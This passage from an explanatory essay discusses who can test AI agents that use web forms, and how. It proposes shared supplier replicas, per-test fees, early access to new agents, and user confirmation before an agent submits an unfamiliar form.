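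But a developer can't do all the testing alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain how the available controls depend on who governs the interaction. They distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs every agent, so it can test and change the whole system.
- Several organisations share a set of rules, for example on a trading platform. The rules could require tests before an agent enters, and divide the cost.
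- Agents deal with strangers on the open internet, where no common authority can require anything.

The report is mainly about agents that deal with other agents, but the same division applies to forms and the people behind them. The clinic is in the open-internet situation. Reid and colleagues note that consumer agents such as OpenClaw are starting to use companies' customer services. People can start using these agents without asking a risk or compliance department, so there may be no organisation on the other side to arrange a test with. Hammond and colleagues say that legal liability for harms that no single AI system caused still needs work.

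The time and expense of testing are another obstacle. If 20 developers each tested the same 5,000 clinics, they would run 100,000 tests, and the clinics would spend much of their time helping. But if those clinics bought their forms from ten suppliers, each supplier could maintain one replica of its product and a list of the assumptions built into it. The 20 developers would then need only 200 tests. They could pay the suppliers a fee per test, and the suppliers could pay to repair faults in their own products. Each clinic would provide only local details, such as how many calls its receptionist can make.

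Suppliers would also need access to new agents before release. Browser developers have already given server owners similar access. In September 2024, according to *Planned changes to Cloudflare's post-quantum deployment*, Chrome enabled a new version of its keys for a small fraction of users of Canary, its earliest test release, so that server owners could test against some real browsers. Reid and colleagues describe evaluation as continuing throughout an agent's life, so suppliers would need this access, and the fees, again whenever the agent's underlying model changes.

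Shared replicas don't help with one-off systems such as Philadelphia's tip site, whose owners may not know that a new agent exists. Often only the agent's developer can act before release. The developer could make the agent ask the user to confirm before it submits an unfamiliar form. Users might get used to confirming without reading, and the agent would be slower and less convenient, but the delay and inconvenience would fall on the people who benefit from the agent.
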